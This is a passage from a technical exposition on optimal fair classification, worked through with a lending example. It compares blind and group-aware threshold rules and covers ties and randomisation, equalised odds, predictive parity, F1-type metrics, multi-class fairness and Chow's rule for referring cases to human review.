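| 90% | 25.9% | 27.2% |
| 100% (group known) | 25.6% | 26.5% |

Even a trait that matches the group only 70% of the time removes most of the damage. With a tolerance of 0.09, the lender uses a threshold of 0.675 for applicants whose trait is typical of group 1 and 0.342 for the others, and it no longer refuses the strongest applicants. But the gain comes entirely from guessing the group better, since the trait does not help predict repayment.

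The same structure extends to any number of groups. Yang and colleagues, who treat each combination of sensitive features as a group of its own, write S for an applicant's combination. For demographic parity and the ordinary error rate, their result amounts to the threshold

θ(x) = 1/2 + (1/2) Σ t_m P(S = m | X = x)/P(S = m),

where the sum is over all combinations m and the multipliers t_m sum to zero. For the criteria based on error rates, the probabilities of belonging to a combination and having a particular label take the place of P(S = m | X = x). If the lender wants parity for sex and race separately, each feature has its own set of multipliers and the corrections add up.

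Yang and colleagues also compared blind and group-aware methods on two standard data sets, one recording adults' incomes and the other, COMPAS, recording whether criminal defendants reoffended. The difference in performance was larger on COMPAS. They attribute this to its smaller size, because a blind rule also needs good estimates of the group probabilities. This is plausible, but a difference in how well the features reveal the group would have the same effect even with unlimited data. *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (2026) covers blind and group-aware rules for problems with more than two labels, and gets from one to the other with little more than a change of notation.

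### The case against blind rules

Before most of this theory existed, Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017) argued in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* that what they call disparate learning processes defeat their own purpose. These methods use the group during training but produce a classifier that does not take it as an input. They aim to avoid both treatment disparity (formally treating groups differently) and impact disparity (unequal outcomes).

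Lipton and colleagues' first objection is that a blind classifier can reproduce any group-aware rule if it can calculate the group from the other features. They conclude that such a classifier should be no less legally suspect than one that uses the group openly. They add that blind methods give developers an incentive to add features that predict the group but are unrelated to the outcome. The trait in the table above is such a feature, and a 70% match with the group was enough to reduce the error rate by 6.6 percentage points.

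The second objection is that a blind rule treats members of the same group differently for irrelevant reasons. Lipton and colleagues simulated a company that had hired only on work experience, which averaged 11 years for men and 5 for women. The data also recorded hair length, and women tended to have longer hair. They trained a blind classifier on these data using a published method that limits disparity. The classifier brought the hiring rates for men and women close together by favouring long hair. Several women with more than 12 years of experience lost the job because their hair was short, and some men with little experience gained one because theirs was long.

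A second experiment used data on about 9,000 real applicants to a master's programme in computer science. Men and women had almost equal admission rates, so Lipton and colleagues created a bias by relabelling a quarter of the admitted women as rejected. Although the other features predicted gender only slightly better than chance, the blind method still reversed decisions about applicants according to how typical of men or women their features were. It newly rejected 43 applicants, 5 of whom were women.

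*Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) examines the incentives in this case. The blind classifier favours applicants from subfields that more women have chosen in the past, such as human-computer interaction, over those from male-dominated subfields such as machine learning. This penalises women who enter male-dominated subfields, so the method risks reinforcing the pattern it was supposed to correct.

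The third objection is about accuracy. Theorem 4 of Lipton and colleagues states that, for the same pair of acceptance rates, the best blind rule is never more accurate than the best group-aware rule, and is equally accurate only if the two rules coincide. The inequality holds because a group-aware lender can always ignore the group. The size of the difference depends on the data. On the admissions data, the blind method could raise the ratio of women's to men's admission rates from 71.4% to at most 77.6%. Group thresholds reached 78.3% at the same accuracy, and nearly 100% with a further accuracy loss of less than one percentage point. On an income data set, the ratio was 29% with the blind method and 52.9% with group thresholds at equal accuracy.

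These comparisons make blind rules look weaker than they are. The tested method replaces the fairness constraint with a convex approximation, and on one credit dataset it worsened both the accuracy and the ratio. Lipton and colleagues acknowledge that such failures are specific to the method. The best blind rule cannot do worse than the unconstrained classifier on both measures, so part of the difference in the experiments comes from the approximation rather than from blindness.

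### What later theory confirmed

Gaucher, Schreuder and Chzhen (2023) characterised the optimal blind classifier under exact demographic parity. Divol and Gaucher (2024) extended the result in *Demographic parity in regression and classification within the unawareness framework*. They also proved that the complaint about ranking holds more generally, since blind scores with the same distribution in both groups cannot rank the members of each group strictly by class probability. The theorem assumes that class probabilities are distributed differently in the two groups and that no features reveal the group with certainty.

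Suppose, for contradiction, that a blind score kept the strict order within each group. The score would then determine the class probability. Since any set of features can occur in either group, the conversion from score to class probability would have to be the same in both. But parity gives the scores the same distribution in each group, so the class probabilities would also have the same distribution, contrary to the assumption. The conflict disappears when the lender may use the group, because the conversion can then differ between groups.

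For yes-or-no decisions, Divol and Gaucher use a weaker standard that they call envy-freeness. A rule violates it if, within one group, the rule rejects someone the unconstrained rule would accept and accepts someone the unconstrained rule would reject. They prove that the optimal blind classifier generally violates this standard unless all its changes are in the same direction. The lender with one feature is an exception because it only takes loans away. With the 70% trait, the lender violates the standard. It refuses a loan to a member of group 0 with a repayment probability of 0.6 if the trait suggests group 1, but gives one to another member of group 0 with a probability of 0.4.

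They also found that under a blind parity constraint, a lender may approve an applicant it would have refused if defaults were less costly. When this happens, no single fair score can give the best blind decisions at every cost level just by moving the cutoff. A lender that may use the group does not have this problem.

### Replies from law and privacy

None of this makes group thresholds lawful. An employer subject to section 703(l) cannot choose the group-aware optimum, however accurate it is, and has to compare the best blind rule with other blind rules or with a different test. Lipton and colleagues accept that the legal status of treatment disparity is debated and that in some settings people may consider group thresholds discriminatory in themselves.

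They also note that blind methods fit well with the Supreme Court's decision in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). The Court ruled against the city of New Haven, which had thrown out the results of a firefighter promotion exam after seeing how they differed by race, but it left employers free to consider fairness to all groups when they design a test in advance. A blind rule that an employer fixes before anyone applies resembles such a design.

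The resemblance is weaker for the optimal blind rule, whose threshold contains an explicit estimate of the applicant's group. An employer that estimated the probability that each applicant is a woman and adjusted the cutoff accordingly would face the objection that it was indirectly using different cutoffs for men and women. A model that makes the same decisions without showing the estimate treats applicants the same way, but is harder to challenge.

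Privacy is another reason to prefer blind rules. Chen and colleagues point out that methods that need each person's group at decision time are impractical where privacy protections make it unavailable. A blind rule needs group data only for a training sample, which could consist of volunteers, so later applicants need not disclose their group. But the lender then assigns every applicant a probability of belonging to each ethnic group, which some applicants may find as intrusive as being asked.

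A lender can prevent the hair-length problem by removing features that have no bearing on repayment, but it then gives up the information that let it satisfy the constraint with little loss of accuracy. In the example, a lender that drops the 70% trait again refuses the most reliable applicants, including those in group 0.

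## When one threshold per group is not enough

A lender that is allowed to use group membership can meet demographic parity, equal opportunity or predictive equality with one threshold per group, as long as the class probabilities vary continuously. One threshold per group may not be enough when many applicants share a class probability, when a constraint fixes two rates at once, or when the constraint is not linear in the classifier.

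### Ties

Credit scorecards often sort applicants into a few classes, so many applicants have the same score. Suppose half of group 1 and a quarter of group 0 have a class probability of 0.8, and everyone else has 0.3. The groups are again equally large. With a threshold of 1/2, the lender accepts 50% of group 1 and 25% of group 0, and its error rate is 26.25%.

Under demographic parity the thresholds are 1/2 − λ for group 0 and 1/2 + λ for group 1. As λ rises from zero, no decision changes until λ = 0.2, when group 0's threshold reaches 0.3. Just below that value, group 1's acceptance rate is 25 percentage points higher than group 0's. Just above it, the lender accepts all of group 0, whose rate is then 50 points higher than group 1's. No λ gives equal rates if the lender must treat everyone on the threshold alike. At λ = 0.2 exactly, accepting or refusing the group 0 applicants on the threshold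 gives the same penalised total, so the lender can accept a third of them, chosen by lot. It then accepts 0.25 + 0.75 × 1/3 = 50% of group 0, and its error rate is 31.25%.

Without a lottery, the lender can accept 0%, 50% or 100% of group 1 and 0%, 25%, 75% or 100% of group 0. The two acceptance rates are equal only if it accepts nobody, which gives an error rate of 48.75%, or everybody, which gives 51.25%. Raising the tolerance for a gap between the rates does not help this lender until the tolerance reaches 25 percentage points. With a lottery, each extra point of tolerance lowers the error rate by 0.2 points.

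Agarwal and Deshpande (2022), in *On the Power of Randomization in Fair Classification and Representation*, prove that accepting the same top fraction r of each group remains the best way to reach exact demographic parity when there are ties. The lender needs a lottery for at most one class probability in each group. The error rate is a convex, piecewise linear function of r whose slope changes only where one group's cut passes from one class probability to the next, so the lender needs to check only those values of r and the endpoints 0 and 1. In the example, the values to check are 0, 1/4, 1/2 and 1, with error rates of 48.75%, 33.75%, 31.25% and 51.25%. The error rate is lowest at r = 1/2, where the cut in group 1 falls between its two class probabilities, so only group 0 needs a lottery. Agarwal and Deshpande prove similar results for predictive equality and equal opportunity.

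The Neyman–Pearson lemma leaves the decision open for inputs exactly on the threshold, and Zeng and colleagues use this freedom to extend their result on linear constraints to distributions with ties. In *Optimal Binary Classification Beyond Accuracy*, Singh and Khim (2021) prove a related result for a single population with any distribution. It covers every performance measure that depends only on the shares of true and false positives and negatives and never gets worse when the classifier corrects a mistake. For each such measure and any given randomised rule, some rule with one threshold and one acceptance probability at the threshold does at least as well. Randomisation at the threshold may be needed to get the best score. For example, if all applicants look identical and the measure is the share of true positives times the share of true negatives, every deterministic rule scores zero,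 while accepting each applicant with probability one half does best.

A lottery treats people with identical prospects differently. Agarwal and Deshpande also mention, citing earlier work, that the same person may get a different answer on a second try. In the example, a group 0 applicant with a one-in-three chance of acceptance who applies three times has a 70% chance of being accepted at least once. Repeat applications like this would also destroy the parity that the lottery created. The lender could avoid this by drawing once per person, or by breaking ties with a detail unrelated to repayment, such as the last digits of a customer number. The rule is then deterministic and repeatable, but people with equal prospects still get different answers. The best rule that gives them the same answer refuses everybody, including the applicants with an 80% chance of repaying.

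With detailed features, exact ties are rare, so the choice between a randomised and a deterministic classifier matters less. *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* compared randomised and deterministic versions of two methods on four data sets, aiming for a demographic disparity of at most 0.1 percentage points. Accuracy differed by at most 0.9 points between the versions. The deterministic version had the larger disparity in seven of the eight comparisons, by up to 1.1 points. Every version missed the target, with disparities between 0.4 and 5.9 points, so whether the classifier was randomised was not the main obstacle to parity.

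### Equalised odds

Equalised odds needs two multipliers, λ₁ for the gap in true positive rates and λ₂ for the gap in false positive rates. As before, r_a and d_a are the shares of the population that are repayers and defaulters in group a. Adding the two penalties and writing 2η − 1 as η − (1 − η) gives the rule

η × [1 − (2a − 1)λ₁/r_a] > (1 − η) × [1 + (2a − 1)λ₂/d_a].

The left bracket is the value of accepting a repayer from group a, and the right bracket is the cost of accepting a defaulter. Without the constraint both are 1. If both are positive, the rule is again a threshold for each group:

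θ_a = [1 + (2a − 1)λ₂/d_a] / [2 − (2a − 1)λ₁/r_a + (2a − 1)λ₂/d_a].

Hardt and colleagues show graphically when thresholds can satisfy both requirements. Each group has its own ROC curve, with the false positive rate on the horizontal axis. The lender can also choose randomly between two thresholds to reach any point on the straight line between their points on the curve, so it can reach everything between the curve and the diagonal. Equalised odds requires both groups to be at the same point, which must therefore lie in both groups' regions.

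The same picture applies to a lender that has only a model's yes-or-no answers. Its rule then consists of four acceptance probabilities, one for each combination of model answer and group, and a linear program finds the best values. Suppose the model accepts everyone in the original example population with a class probability above 1/2. The best adjustment accepts 12 in 17 of the group 1 applicants that the model accepts. In group 0 it accepts everyone the model accepts, plus 1 in 17 of the rest. Both groups then have a true positive rate of 9/17 and a false positive rate of 3/17, and the error rate rises from 25% to 29.9%.

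A lender that knows the class probabilities can do better. At a false positive rate of F, the true positive rates on the two ROC curves are

group 1: 2F^(1/2) − F

group 0: 3F^(2/3) − 2F.

Group 1's curve is higher everywhere except at the two ends, where the lender accepts nobody or everybody. With a single threshold per group, the lender can therefore satisfy exact equalised odds only by accepting nobody or everybody. The points available to both groups are those on or below group 0's curve, and the best of them is on the curve.

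If the lender accepts a fraction T of repayers and a fraction F of defaulters in both groups, the overall error rate is (5/12)(1 − T) + (7/12)F, because 5/12 of all applicants would repay. The lender should therefore lower group 0's threshold as long as each extra point of F adds at least 7/5 points to T. At threshold θ, the slope of group 0's curve is 2θ/(1 − θ), which equals 7/5 at θ = 7/17, or about 0.412. At that threshold, the lender accepts 63.1% of repayers and 20.4% of defaulters in group 0.

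In group 1, a single threshold with the same false positive rate would accept 69.9% of repayers, which is too many. The lender has to make its decisions in group 1 less accurate, and it can do so in many ways:

- use a threshold of 0.512, but refuse a random 14.5% of the applicants above it
- use a threshold of 0.633, and also accept a random 8% of the applicants below it
- accept applicants with class probabilities between 0.547 and 0.965 and refuse all others, including the most reliable 3.5%.

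All three give an overall error rate of 27.2%, the lowest possible under exact equalised odds. The last one doesn't randomise, so randomisation is optional here, but one threshold per group is still not enough. The overall error rate is higher than under any of the three criteria in the previous section, including demographic parity at 26.5%. Most of the increase is in group 1, whose error rate rises from 25% to 28.6%, while group 0's is 25.9%.

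The best rule is not unique because the multipliers, λ₁ = 1/4 and λ₂ = −1/4, make both brackets zero for group 1. Accepting or rejecting any member of group 1 then gives the same penalised total, whatever their class probability. If either bracket were nonzero, some change in group 1 would lower the penalised total, and the best point would be on the edge of group 1's region instead of inside it. For group 0 the brackets are 2.5 and 1.75, so the lender accepts an applicant when the odds of repayment exceed 1.75/2.5 = 0.7, which again gives the threshold 7/17.

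Deliberately making worse decisions for one group is hard to defend to its members, because it does nothing for the other group. Hardt and colleagues defend equalised odds by the incentive it gives the lender. The criterion shifts the burden of poor prediction from the disadvantaged group to the lender, which can recover the lost accuracy by collecting features that predict repayment better in group 0.

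### Equalised odds with a small tolerance

A tolerance δ lets the lender set group 1's true positive rate δ above group 0's and its false positive rate δ below group 0's. Both changes move group 1 towards its own ROC curve, and the error rate falls by half a percentage point for each percentage point of tolerance. Group 1 reaches the curve at a tolerance of about 2.9 percentage points. At smaller tolerances, the best rule for group 1 is still not a single threshold.

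| Largest gap in either rate | Lowest error, any rule | Lowest error, one threshold per group |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27.2% | 41.7% |
| 0.01 | 26.7% | 34.7% |
| 0.02 | 26.2% | 30.0% |
| 0.03 | 25.8% | 25.8% |
| 0.05 | 25.6% | 25.6% |

For tolerances in the lower part of the table, the equal-opportunity thresholds already keep the gap in false positive rates within the limit, so one multiplier is enough. But with a tolerance of one percentage point, the best pair of single thresholds accepts only 10.1% of group 1 and 7.4% of group 0, because the two ROC curves are close enough to meet that tolerance only near their ends.

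These numbers contradict a theorem in the 2024 preprint by Zeng and colleagues. According to the theorem, for every positive tolerance, some rule with one threshold per group is optimal under equalised odds, with λ₁ strictly below r_1 and λ₂ strictly above −d_1. In the example, r_1 and d_1 are both 1/4, and the multipliers equal the excluded limits for every tolerance below 2.9 points. Near those limits, group 1's threshold depends on the ratio of two numbers close to zero, so a tiny change in either multiplier can move the threshold almost anywhere between 0 and 1. The 2026 journal version also covers equalised odds, and anyone applying its result should check that it allows for this case.

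### Predictive parity

Predictive parity is practical for lenders because it compares groups by the share of accepted applicants who repay, which lenders can observe. They can't observe their true positive rate directly because they never find out whether a refused applicant would have repaid.

Because the criterion is not linear, tossing a coin to choose between two rules that satisfy it can produce a rule that violates it. In the example population, with threshold θ, the share of repayers among those accepted is (1 + θ)/2 in group 1 and (1 + 2θ)/3 in group 0. Thresholds of 0.5 in group 1 and 0.625 in group 0 make both shares 75%, and thresholds of 0.8 and 0.85 make both 90%. If the lender chooses between these pairs with a fair coin, the shares are 79.3% in group 1 and 77.1% in group 0, because the groups' acceptance rates fall by different proportions from the first pair to the second.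 The permitted rules therefore do not form a convex set, so the earlier proof that a suitable multiplier exists does not apply.

One threshold per group can still be optimal under predictive parity. *Fair Bayes-Optimal Classifiers Under Predictive Parity* (Zeng, Dobriban and Cheng, 2022) gives a sufficient condition. If, under the unconstrained rule, the share of positive predictions that are correct is at least as high in every group as the highest base rate of any group, then every optimal rule under predictive parity uses one threshold per group and randomizes only at ties. This condition always holds when no group's base rate exceeds the cost parameter c, so it suits lenders for whom defaults are very costly, or schools with few places and many applicants.

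The example population meets the condition, since the lowest share is 66.7% and the highest base rate is 50%. The best thresholds are 0.447 in group 1 and 0.585 in group 0. With these thresholds, 72.3% of accepted applicants in each group repay, and the error rate is 25.5%. The shifts are opposite to those under the other criteria. The lender becomes more lenient towards group 1, which already had the higher acceptance rate, and stricter towards group 0. The gap in acceptance rates widens from 25 to 38 points, and the gap in true positive rates from 25 to 43.

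The condition fails in another invented population, in which group 0 makes up a tenth of all applicants. Half of group 0 has a class probability of 0.6 and the other half is certain to repay. In group 1, 10% have a class probability of 0.9, 40% have 0.65 and 50% have 0.2. With a threshold of 1/2, the lender accepts all of group 0 and half of group 1. Of those accepted, 80% repay in group 0 and 70% in group 1, and the overall error rate is 24.5%.

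No threshold can bring group 0's share below its base rate of 80%, because a higher threshold only raises the share. A lender with one threshold per group must therefore raise group 1's share to 80%. This cuts group 1's acceptance rate from 50% to 16.7% and raises the error rate to 33.5%.

The constrained optimum instead keeps group 1's decisions unchanged and lowers group 0's share to 70%. The lender accepts every group 0 applicant with a class probability of 0.6 but refuses two thirds of the group 0 applicants who are certain to repay. The overall error rate is only 27.8% because the bad decisions affect a small group.

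This is a threshold rule in reverse. Fixing the target share at 70% makes the constraint on group 0 linear, with weight η − 0.7. The rule is then 2η − 1 > λ(η − 0.7), with λ = 10/3. Collecting terms leaves a negative coefficient on η, which reverses the inequality, so the lender accepts applicants with η < 1 and holds a lottery among those with η = 1.

Which rule is better depends on the sizes of the groups. In this population, ordinary thresholds become optimal if group 1 makes up less than about 77% of applicants. Suppose the majority group has a lower share of repayers among its accepted applicants than the minority has among all its applicants, and enough of the majority's members have class probabilities somewhat above c. Zeng and colleagues prove that no rule with one threshold per group is then optimal once the majority is large enough. They describe the result as unfairness within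 the minority group, since its most qualified members lose out. Their algorithm for predictive parity first checks whether the data meet a condition under which one threshold per group is optimal, and issues a warning if they don't.

### Several criteria at once

Jiang and Dobriban (2025), in *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics*, combine these ideas to meet several criteria approximately, since the exact versions are often incompatible. They choose each group's true and false positive rates, then construct the classifier. The rates must lie in the region achievable by randomising between thresholds, as in the picture for equalised odds. Demographic parity, equal opportunity and predictive equality are linear constraints on the rates within this region.

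Predictive parity becomes linear if the lender fixes a target q for the share of repayers among the accepted. Two groups differ by at most δ exactly when some q is within δ/2 of both shares. With base rate π_a and rates T_a and F_a, the upper limit for group a is

π_a T_a ≤ (q + δ/2) × [π_a T_a + (1 − π_a)F_a],

and the lower limit has the same form. The method solves a linear program for each q on a grid and keeps the best solution. Jiang and Dobriban prove that the best result over all permitted values of q is the optimum of the original problem, so the only loss from this step comes from the spacing of the grid.

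One version of the method reaches the chosen rates by starting from thresholds and replacing some decisions with random ones that ignore the applicant's features. The rule that refused a random 14.5% of group 1 applicants above a threshold is a simple case. Many combinations of thresholds and randomization give the same rates, and the method picks the one that changes the fewest decisions.

Jiang and Dobriban tested the method on COMPAS with two groups and on ACSIncome, a data set of incomes from a US census survey, with five groups. They limited the gaps between groups to 5 percentage points each for the acceptance rate, the true positive rate, the false positive rate and the share of positive predictions that were correct.

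| | COMPAS: accuracy | Acceptance gap | Predictive parity gap | ACSIncome: accuracy | Acceptance gap | Predictive parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 68% | 28 | 7 | 79% | 25 | 23 |
| Demographic parity only | 67% | 6 | 15 | 78% | 6 | 35 |
| All four limits | 61% | 5 | 7 | 69% | 5 | 7 |

Demographic parity alone lowered accuracy by about one point but widened the predictive parity gap on both data sets, the same conflict as in the example population. Adding the other limits lowered accuracy by another 6 and 9 points. The predictive parity gap was still slightly above its limit on average, but Jiang and Dobriban count this as a success because the excess is within two standard deviations. Even a version that chose its rates with the test data reached only 62% and 69% accuracy, so little of the loss is due to the method.

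Disparity increased on other measures. On ACSIncome, the gap between groups in the share of negative predictions that are wrong rose from 8 to 23 points. When Jiang and Dobriban limited this gap and the gaps in predictive parity and true positive rate to 10 points each, accuracy fell to 57% and the gap in false positive rates grew to 57 points.

They report that the method changed only about 3% of decisions on ACSIncome with all four limits. This fits their formal definition, which counts only changes made after the thresholds have moved. The figure can't be relative to the original classifier, because losing ten points of accuracy requires changing at least a tenth of its decisions. The changes made after the thresholds move can affect anyone, including an applicant far above the threshold. Jiang and Dobriban suggest that future methods could restrict the coin tosses to part of the population.

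## F-measure, several classes and the option to abstain

Predictive parity becomes a linear constraint once the lender fixes a target for the share of repayers among the accepted. Fixing a target value for a ratio also gives the best rule when the goal is to maximise that ratio, as with the F-measure. With several classes or an option to abstain, the penalised total still separates into one decision per input, but the classifier now chooses among several penalised scores for each input.

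### The F1 score and other ratios

The F1 score, which Musayev used to compare methods for imbalanced data, is the harmonic mean of the true positive rate and the share of positive predictions that are correct, so it is high only if both are high. Let TP = E[fη] be the share of the population that the lender accepts and that would repay, and let π be the base rate. Then

F1 = 2TP / (π + E[f]).

To find the best rule, ask whether any rule can score above some value v. Multiplying out the denominator turns the question into a linear one:

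E[f(2η − v)] > vπ.

The left side is largest when the lender accepts exactly the applicants with η > v/2. As v rises, this maximum falls and the right side grows, so the two are equal at only one v. That v is the best achievable F1, and the optimal threshold is half of it. It acts like a Lagrange multiplier because each unit added to the denominator of F1 requires adding v to the numerator to keep the ratio at v.

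In the example population, the two sides meet when

(1 − θ)² + (2/3)(1 − θ)³ = (5/3)θ,

which gives θ ≈ 0.356 and a best F1 of about 0.712. The lender can also reach this point by repeated halving. The threshold 1/2 has an F1 of 0.684, so the lender next tries 0.342. That raises F1 to 0.711, and half of 0.711 is already 0.356. The lender now accepts 53% of applicants instead of 37.5%, and its error rate rises from 25% to 27.3%.

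A cost threshold depends only on the two costs, but the F1 threshold depends on the whole population. It would be 0.382 if all applicants resembled group 1 and 0.318 if they all resembled group 0. An applicant with a repayment probability of 0.35 would therefore get a loan in a population like group 0, but not in one like group 1 or in the mixture. The F1 threshold is never above 1/2, and weak features make it much lower. If 1% of cases are positive and the features carry no information, the best F1 is about 0.02, achieved by predicting positive for everyone.

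Koyejo, Natarajan and colleagues, in *Consistent Binary Classification with Generalized Performance Metrics* (2014), prove the general result. It covers every measure of the form

(c₀ + c₁TP + c₂E[f]) / (d₀ + d₁TP + d₂E[f]),

where the constants may depend on the base rate. If v is the best achievable value, the threshold is

θ = (d₂v − c₂) / (c₁ − d₁v),

provided that c₁ is larger than d₁v. If it is smaller, the inequality reverses and the rule accepts applicants below the threshold.

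| Measure | Optimal threshold | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | half the best F1 | 0.356 |
| Jaccard index, TP divided by the share who repay, are accepted, or both | J/(1 + J), where J is the best value | 0.356 |
| Average of the true positive and true negative rates | the base rate | 0.417 |
| True positive rate alone | 0 | 0 |
| Share of the accepted who repay | the best achievable share | approaches 1 |

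F1 and the Jaccard index have the same best threshold because each increases with the other. The last two measures are poor goals on their own because one is best when the lender accepts everybody and the other when it accepts almost nobody. Koyejo and colleagues checked several of the formulas on a made-up population with ten possible inputs. For each measure, the best of all 1,024 yes-or-no rules matched the predicted threshold rule.

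Singh and Khim describe this result, and one by Narasimhan and colleagues from the same year, as requiring a continuously distributed class probability. Koyejo and colleagues state a weaker condition, which allows a countable set of inputs. Ties don't matter for ratios of this kind anyway, because at the best v, accepting or refusing an applicant exactly on the threshold leaves the difference between the two sides unchanged.

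Other measures do require randomizing at the threshold, which Singh and Khim's theorem allows. In one of their experiments, a third of cases have probability 0 of being positive, a third 1/2 and a third 1, and the measure is the share of true positives times the share of true negatives. Accepting either the top third or the top two thirds scores 1/6, or about 0.167. Accepting the top third and a random half of the middle third scores 25/144, or about 0.174, which no deterministic rule can match. Under F1, the best rule for the same population accepts all of the top two thirds.

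### Adjusted scores for several classes

Suppose the lender now sorts applicants into three classes: those who will pay on time, pay late or default. Write η_k(x,a) for the probability of class k and f_k for the probability that the rule predicts it. Without a constraint, the rule with the fewest errors predicts the likeliest class. Demographic parity requires the lender to predict each class equally often in both groups, so each class has its own multiplier λ_k. The accuracy minus the penalties is

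E[Σ f_k × (η_k − (2a − 1)λ_k/p_a)],

where the sum is over classes and p_a is again the share of group a. The best choice at each input is the class with the highest adjusted score,

η_k(x,a) − (2a − 1)λ_k/p_a.

*Fairness guarantee in multi-class classification* (Denis, Elie and colleagues, 2021) proves that this rule is optimal. Its version multiplies every score by p_a, which does not change the chosen class. Adding the same number to every λ_k also leaves decisions unchanged, so three classes need only two independent multipliers under exact parity. Two classes need only one, and comparing their scores recovers the group thresholds from the group-aware case. If the lender tolerates a gap of δ in each class, λ_k is zero for any class whose gap is strictly below δ.

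For a worked example, take two equally large groups. Most applicants are clear cases:

- 50% of group 1 and 40% of group 0 have probabilities of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05 for paying on time, paying late and defaulting
- 10% of each group have 0.20, 0.60 and 0.20
- 20% of group 1 and 30% of group 0 have 0.05, 0.15 and 0.80.

The remaining applicants are close calls, and each row of the table describes 10% of one group. The multipliers are 0.04 for "on time", 0 for "late" and −0.04 for "default".

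| Group | Probabilities: on time, late, default | Adjusted scores | Change in prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45, 0.40, 0.15 | 0.37, 0.40, 0.23 | on time to late |
| 1 | 0.15, 0.45, 0.40 | 0.07, 0.45, 0.48 | late to default |
| 0 | 0.40, 0.45, 0.15 | 0.48, 0.45, 0.07 | late to on time |
| 0 | 0.15, 0.40, 0.45 | 0.23, 0.40, 0.37 | default to late |

Before the adjustment, the lender predicted "on time" for 60% of group 1 and 40% of group 0, and "default" for 20% and 40%. Afterwards, it predicts "on time" for 50% of each group, "late" for 20% and "default" for 30%. The error rate rises from 29% to 30%. The share predicted "late" was already 20% in both groups, but half of the applicants now in that class had a different prediction before, because equalising the other two classes moves some applicants into "late" and others out of it.

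Denis and colleagues assume that the difference between any two class probabilities is continuously distributed in each group, and they add a little random noise to estimated probabilities to make this hold. *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* drops the assumption and allows a lottery among classes that tie for the highest score. Its main theorem also covers any constraint that is linear in the counts of true and predicted classes within each group. For each group a, let V_a(i,j) be the value of predicting class j for someone whose true class is i. This value is 1 if i = j and 0 otherwise, minus the penalty that the prediction adds. When the rule may not use the group, the adjusted score of class j is

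Σ P(A = a, Y = i | X = x) × V_a(i,j),

summed over all groups a and classes i. The lender thus averages the value of each prediction over everything the applicant might turn out to be. Under demographic parity, the penalty does not depend on the true class, so it adds to or subtracts from η_j. Under equal opportunity, it applies only to correct predictions, which rescales the class's probability, as in the binary case. Equalised odds also puts a price on particular mistakes, so the score for "on time" can depend on the probability of "late".

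### What the entropy term buys

Ties cause a practical difficulty: the multipliers identify the tied classes but do not determine how to divide applicants among them. The penalised optimum also has kinks as a function of the multipliers, which slows down the search for the right ones. *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier* deals with both problems by rewarding a small amount of randomness. It subtracts τ times the entropy, −Σ f_k log f_k averaged over inputs, from the error rate. Entropy is zero for a deterministic rule and largest for one that picks every class equally often. The optimal rule then predicts class k with probability

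exp(s_k/τ) / Σ exp(s_j/τ),

where s_k is the adjusted score. Each set of multipliers now gives exactly one rule, and the function the computer minimises to find them is smooth.

The entropy reward raises the lowest error rate by at most τ log m, where m is the number of classes. With three classes and τ = 0.01, that is 1.1 percentage points. *Randomized multi-class classification under system constraints* (Chzhen, Hebiri and Taturyan, 2025) proves the same kind of bound and shows that the smoothed optimum still meets the original limits exactly.

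The rule makes ordinary decisions partly random. With adjusted scores of 0.37, 0.40 and 0.23 and τ = 0.01, it predicts "late" about 95% of the time and "on time" about 5%. With two classes, a steep curve replaces the sharp threshold, and an applicant 0.02 above the threshold has a 98% chance of acceptance. A smaller τ brings the rule closer to deterministic, but makes the optimisation less smooth and weakens the guarantees for estimated rules.

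### Chow's rule and the cost of abstaining

A lender may also leave a case undecided and refer it to a loan officer. Chzhen and colleagues credit C. Chow with introducing this option in 1957. Suppose a referral costs κ and an error costs 1. Predicting the likeliest class costs 1 − max η_k on average, so the lender should refer the applicant when

max η_k < 1 − κ.

This is Chow's rule. With two classes, the lender refers applicants whose class probability lies between κ and 1 − κ, and refers nobody if κ is above 1/2.

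Often the lender knows how many cases its loan officers can handle but not what a referral costs. It then wants as few errors as possible among the cases it decides, while referring at most a share α of all applicants. If f_r is the probability of referral, the Lagrangian is

E[Σ f_k(1 − η_k) + λf_r] − λα.

At each input, the lender abstains if λ is smaller than 1 − max η_k and otherwise predicts the most likely class. This is again Chow's rule, with λ in place of κ, so the multiplier on the cap equals the cost of abstaining.

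In the example population, the lender refers a share 1 − 2λ of each group, and errors on the remaining cases make up λ² of all applicants. Capping referrals at 20% therefore gives λ = 0.4, so the lender refers applicants with scores between 0.4 and 0.6, and errors fall from 25% of all applicants to 16%. Referring a random fifth would only reduce them to 20%. Referring one more percentage point of applicants would reduce errors by about 0.4 points, so the lender should refer fewer people if a referral costs more than 0.4 times as much as an error. The cost of a referral should include the loan officers' own mistakes, which this calculation leaves out.

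The lender can also cap the error rate and minimise referrals. Capping errors at 16% of all applicants gives the same rule, but the multiplier is 1/0.4 = 2.5 because it measures referrals avoided per additional error.

Unequal costs make the referral range lopsided. For the public lender, refusing someone who would repay costs 4 and a default costs 1. If it pays 0.5 for a review, it accepts applicants whose probability of repayment is above 0.5, refuses those below 0.125 and refers the rest. Reviews are worthwhile for this lender only if they cost less than 0.8, the expected cost of either decision at its original threshold of 0.2.

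### Several system limits together

Chzhen and colleagues treat referral as one more possible prediction, so the lender can combine a cap on referrals with fairness limits. Each limit adds its own penalty to the cost of the predictions it concerns, and the rule picks the prediction with the lowest total. In the example population with a 20% cap on referrals, adding fairness limits has the following effects.

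| Requirements | Accepted, groups 1 and 0 | Referred, groups 1 and 0 | Errors, share of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referral cap only | 40.0%, 16.0% | 20.0%, 20.0% | 16.0% |
| Cap and equal acceptance rates | 27.8%, 27.8% | 32.0%, 8.0% | 16.8% |
| Cap, equal acceptance and equal referral rates | 28.5%, 28.5% | 20.0%, 20.0% | 17.4% |

Equal acceptance rates add 0.8 percentage points of error here, compared with 1.5 when the lender has to decide every case. Part of this reduction comes from referring four times as large a share of group 1 as of group 0. A lender that limits only acceptances can satisfy the constraint by making one group wait for a human decision. Limiting referrals as well prevents this but adds another 0.6 percentage points of error.

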